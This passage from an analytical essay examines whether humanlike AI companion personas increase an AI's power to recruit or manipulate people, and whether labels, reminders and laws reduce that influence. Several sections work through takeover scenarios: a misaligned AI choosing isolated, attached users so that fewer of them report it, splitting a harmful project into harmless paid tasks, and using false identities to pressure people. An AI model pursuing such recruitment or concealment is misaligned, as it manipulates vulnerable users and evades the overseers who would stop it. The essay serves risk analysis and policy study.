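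A persona could also affect the motives on the list. Users may tell a companion secrets that could later be used to blackmail them, and a companion can flatter them, though both can happen to some extent with a plain assistant. A persona's effect on ideology is more distinctive. A user who believes that their chatbot friend is conscious and in danger of deletion already has a cause in protecting it, whereas a human officer who has befriended someone still needs to offer them one.

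Some research on influence between people supports the sceptic. Gordon (1996) combined 69 studies of flattery and similar tactics, and found that people liked the flatterer more but did not reliably reward them. Making a small request before a larger one explains only about 2% to 3% of the variation in whether people comply with the larger one. Burger and colleagues (1997) found that the urge to return a favour was much weaker after a week. One sceptical reviewer of this research concludes that a misaligned AI could not count on manipulating individuals, and is more worried about long-term dependence on AI companions.

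These studies mostly measure average effects over short periods, often in situations where people gave up little by complying. A recruiter can succeed by persuading only a few people, even if the average effect is small.

### Rare effects among a billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose that a plain assistant serving that many people wanted help with something harmful, and that one user in a million would agree. That is 1,200 people. If a persona doubled the rate, it would add 1,200 more. In general,

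extra helpers = N × p × (R − 1),

where N is the number of users the system asks, p is the share who would help a plain assistant, and R is the rate with the persona divided by the rate without it.

The average would hardly move. Even if each extra helper's opinion of the AI shifted by 100 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else's changed, the average shift would be

1,200 × 100 / 1,200,000,000 = 0.0001 points.

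No feasible experiment could detect this. Researchers would need about 24 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of two in a million from one in a million. If nobody in a trial of 2,000 participants agreed to help, that would show only that the true rate was probably below 0.15%. Among 1.2 billion users, there could still be up to 1.8 million helpers. The small average effects in persuasion experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a persona could recruit a few thousand people.

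They don't show that it could, either, because nobody knows any of the inputs except the number of users. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and the true rate for a seriously harmful request might be a thousand times lower or higher. R could be 1, or very large if almost nobody would take such a risk for a plain assistant. The closest thing to an observed rate comes from Lopez's Reddit cases. If there were 10,000 of them, her other estimates imply that about one daily ChatGPT user in 63,000 worked on a project for an AI, though these projects were mostly legal and fairly pleasant.

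Whether extra helpers are enough also depends on what they can do. Nearly any adult can rent a server, so 1,200 extra helpers would be more than enough for Karnofsky's headquarters. But if only one user in a thousand had access to a suitable biology laboratory, about one of those 1,200 helpers would.

Rare effects are even less useful to an AI that has to win over particular people. If one person in a million is susceptible, the chance that a committee of ten includes even one such person is about 1 in 100,000. The scenario in *AI 2027* therefore depends on influence that works on typical officials, which is what ordinary experiments measure. In the story of Sable, the AI can make more use of rare effects because it searches among everyone.

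### Recruits who report the request

An AI that can't predict who will agree to help has to ask many people who will refuse. To find its 1,200 helpers at a rate of one in a million, the plain assistant would have to ask all 1.2 billion users. If only one in 10,000 of them reported the request, the company would receive 120,000 reports. A hostile system would therefore have to choose its targets well or begin with requests that seem harmless.

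A persona might help with both. Users may tell a companion that they are lonely, in debt or angry with an employer, and an attached user may be slower to report a friend. Suppose that an AI picks 200 promising people and that each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is

0.98^200 ≈ 1.8%.

If attachment halves each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the figure becomes

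0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

In this example, the persona makes the AI about seven times more likely to stay hidden, even if it attracts no extra helpers. Researchers who study only compliance would miss this effect. But the numbers are invented, and a user who felt betrayed by Mia might be more likely to report her than to report a plain assistant.

People who talk to others before acting are also harder to recruit. In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants gave the maximum shock, but only 10% did after seeing two other people refuse. So it makes sense for Sable to choose isolated people. An AI companion that replaces a user's friends would remove some of the protection those friends provide.

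Reporting an AI doesn't always stop it. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo causes a public outcry and leads to a new oversight committee, which then votes to keep using the AI. People who later warn that Agent-5 is gathering power have only circumstantial evidence, and others dismiss them. Yudkowsky once suggested a version of the AI-box game with several gatekeepers, in which the AI could talk to each in private and any of them could tell the others. He said he had no time to run it. That version would be a better test than the original game of the objection that someone would report the AI.

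### Help without friendship

An AI may be able to hire people who know they are working for an AI. The Blaze's *AI bots are hiring humans now* describes a website, RentAHuman.ai, where AI agents post tasks, such as collecting a package or attending an event, and people bid to do them for small payments. One listing offered $1 for following a social media account. Another, which the site's founder used as publicity, offered $100 for a photo of someone holding a sign that said an AI had paid them to hold it. Some people on the site are therefore willing to work openly for an AI they have no relationship with, at least when the job is harmless.

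An AI could extend this method by dividing a harmful project into harmless jobs. One person could collect a parcel, another rent a garage and a third install the equipment, without any of them needing to know the purpose. Friendship would be most useful when the AI can't disguise the harm, such as when it asks a researcher to ignore a safety rule.

Deception can also work without a friendly character. In a UK test in 2026, AI agents used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

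Some tasks in the older accounts may not need a person. Karnofsky notes that an AI could rent computing power by posing as a customer, since nobody has to appear in person, and could sign contracts and send payments online. Sable's freelance work is another example. The employers in the story are deceived customers rather than allies, and they care about the quality of the work.

In *AI 2027*, people build the first robot factories for very high pay, while Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month, and a year later people realise that they themselves are obsolete. Sable also replaces its human workers with robots. On these timetables, an AI needs human workers for only a year or two. Mia's kind of attachment could form in that time, but an AI on such a short schedule would probably start with people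 who were already attached to an existing product. It would then have to keep the character they knew, because many of GPT-4o's users refused to accept a replacement.

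## Whether labels, reminders and limits on humanlike design reduce influence

If a persona amplifies an AI's influence, weakening the persona should reduce that influence. The size of the reduction depends on R, the ratio of influence with the persona to influence without it. Removing the persona completely would take away a share of

1 − 1/R

of the total, which is 9% if R is 1.1 and half if R is 2. Legislators have acted on this prediction before anyone has tested it properly. Many of their rules only require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, which leaves its character as it was.

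### Labels and what they leave out

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The gain was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 larger), and almost the same with the AI label as with no label. The message persuaded older people less when it had the AI label than when it had the human one, but age was one of five characteristics that the researchers checked, so this result could be due to chance.

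The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes several earlier experiments in which people thought less of a message or its source when they believed an AI had written it. In one of them, participants rated the AI as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

Unlike a written message, though, Mia holds conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on a chatbot that argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.1 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1).

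In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label. A label can remove only the influence that comes from mistaking an AI for a person. The COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues suggests that this influence can be considerable, but the romance scammers who rely on it are unlikely to obey a labelling law.

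A third group in the experiment saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specific position, persuade with facts and hide that goal. The chatbot moved this group by 6.3 points, about half as much as it moved the other groups. Removing a persona would reduce influence this much only if R were about 2.

In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds made no detectable difference. The instructions shown in the newer experiment also told the chatbot to conceal its goal, so people may have reacted more to the dishonesty than to the attempt at persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the two, because everyone in the third group saw all of the instructions.

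For the woman with the savings, a notice about the commission might therefore be better protection than removing Mia's name and voice. However, the participants had no year-long friendship with the chatbot that could outweigh what they read. The effect might also fade as people get used to such notices, and the notices have to be truthful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of this kind to be binding and open to audit, which could work against a company with a hidden commission but can't work against a misaligned AI, because its developers don't know the goal they would have to disclose.

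### Repeated reminders

New York requires companion apps to keep reminding users that they aren't talking to a human. State assembly member Alex Bores defended the idea in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, disagree and think it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders for users who knowingly sought out a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A reminder might also make a lonely person feel worse by stressing that they are fundamentally different and separate from the thing they are confiding in, according to The Independent's account of their paper.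 Campos-Castillo adds that a young person who died by suicide had written in a final message about wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. Chail similarly hoped to be with Sarai after death.

The paper is an opinion piece with no experiment. The young person's message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused it. The case for reminders is just as weak. In the 15-minute exchanges that Kleinert and colleagues studied, people felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI, but they had no existing bond for the label to weaken. Sarai told Chail that she was a robot, and he carried on with his plan. Michigan State University (2026) says the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them, so even the basic effect is unknown.

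The usual schedule for reminders would also miss many attached users. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice when a conversation starts, at most once a day, and another after every three hours of continuous use. If the woman talks to Mia for half an hour each evening, she will never see the three-hour reminder, and she will probably soon stop reading the opening notice.

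### What the laws require

| Rule | In force from | Main requirements | What it could weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | 5 November 2025 | Notices to all users that they are not talking to a human | Attachment, if reminders work |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; three-hourly reminders for known minors | The false belief that it is human |
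| China's measures on humanlike interaction | 15 July 2026 | Notice that it is an AI; a break reminder after two hours; no induced dependence or emotional manipulation | Attachment, return visits and guilt |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Notice that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | The false belief that it is human |
| New York's 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | For minors, no claims of feelings or a relationship, no flattery and little personal memory | Rapport, guilt, authority and use of private information |
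| California's Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | For minors, similar limits, plus limits on time and memory that only a parent can change | The same, except authority, and return visits |

California and the EU might not require any notice for Mia. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires one for adults only if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, and Mia's users know what she is. An earlier draft would have required reminders for everyone, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm CMS explains that the EU rule has a similar exception for cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that they are dealing with an AI, and that breaking the rule can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission (2026) expects the rule to reduce the risk of manipulation.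 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, run in the week before the rule began to apply, suggests that it won't do so for people who already know they are talking to an AI.

The newest American laws restrict the persona itself, but only for children. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, requires operators that allow children to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. These features are among those that distinguish Mia from a plain assistant. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the law.

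National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* says that Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most of its duties start six months later. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors. This seems to leave a gap in early 2027 when state law will not require the three-hourly reminder for children.

New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes further by barring a chatbot from presenting itself to a minor as an authority figure, implying a professional relationship or voicing personal opinions. The chatbot also can't use personal matters that the child mentioned more than 12 hours earlier. The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps, so it addresses the authority that a plain "savings adviser" might have. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe'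 chatbot behavior with kids*, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a pupil her essay is good might be flattering her or marking her work.

China's measures come closest to covering the savings example, because they protect adults and restrict influence according to its purpose. Just Security reports that they prohibit using emotional manipulation to push users towards decisions that harm their own interests. They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Since February 2025, the EU has separately banned manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm. Both bans on manipulation could apply to a plain assistant, but enforcing them requires a regulator to work out why a user made a decision, which is much harder than checking whether a notice appeared on the screen.

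### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, made a larger change than adding a notice. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. It limited them to two hours of chat a day until then, and afterwards they could still use the characters to make things such as stories and videos.

No one seems to have published an evaluation of what happened to these users. Some may have spent the time with friends, and others may have moved to a different chatbot or lied about their age. The cut-off at 18 makes a fairly good study possible, because users just under and just over that age should otherwise be similar. Researchers with access to both groups could compare their loneliness, sleep and use of other chatbots before and after the ban. But even a clear benefit wouldn't show how much the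 persona had contributed, because the company removed both the conversation and the character.

### Limiting the persona or testing the content

Developers can also test whether a model manipulates people, whatever character it has. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. It doesn't depend on whether the model has a name or claims to be a friend. An AI companion that persuaded a few thousand people to put money into a bad investment fund would probably stay below the threshold.

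OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It later said it would add emotional reliance, a likely effect of a humanlike persona, to its standard safety tests for new models.

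A test that looks only for manipulative tactics could miss most of the influence. In DeepMind's fund experiment, the chatbot was nearly as effective without instructions to manipulate people as with them, so a perfect filter for guilt, fear and flattery might have made little difference. DeepMind's method, which measures how much the chatbot sways people, is better because it also counts influence that comes from choosing which facts to present.

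So a persona limit removes only the influence the persona adds, and a filter for tactics may remove little more. Disclosure has a mixed record. Showing people the chatbot's full instructions halved its effect, but in *Just the Facts*, telling them only about its aim did not detectably reduce it. A persona limit has an advantage against a misaligned AI, because developers can leave out the voice, the invented childhood and the claims of loneliness without knowing its goals, and before anyone suspects a hidden one. The limit may also make answers more accurate, since the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to be warm made more mistakes. I think this is a better case for modest limits than anything in the research on labels. But that case depends on how much influence the persona adds, and a fluent model could still build some rapport without those features.

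### What people would lose

Some people benefit from humanlike companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching videos did not reduce it. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen the app and kept using it, so the survey can't show how many would have recovered anyway, but the benefit would matter even if the true share were small.

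The results for longer use are less favourable. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable benefit to psychological and social health after a month of regular conversations with an AI. But they tested a general sample of adults, and the people who would miss a companion most are probably lonelier than those participants.

The sceptic's argument applies to these benefits too. If comfort comes from being heard, a plain assistant that listens well may provide most of it, just as it provides most of the persuasion, and users would lose little if Mia became less humanlike. But a persona could add much more to comfort than to persuasion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions made people feel more understood without seeming any more helpful.

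How much users lose also depends on when the design changes. Many GPT-4o users grieved when OpenAI withdrew a character they already knew, a loss that someone who starts with a plain assistant would not face. A less humanlike design need not be cold. In the same trial, saying goodbye much more often left people with worse feelings about the coldest version than about the ordinary, unsteered model.
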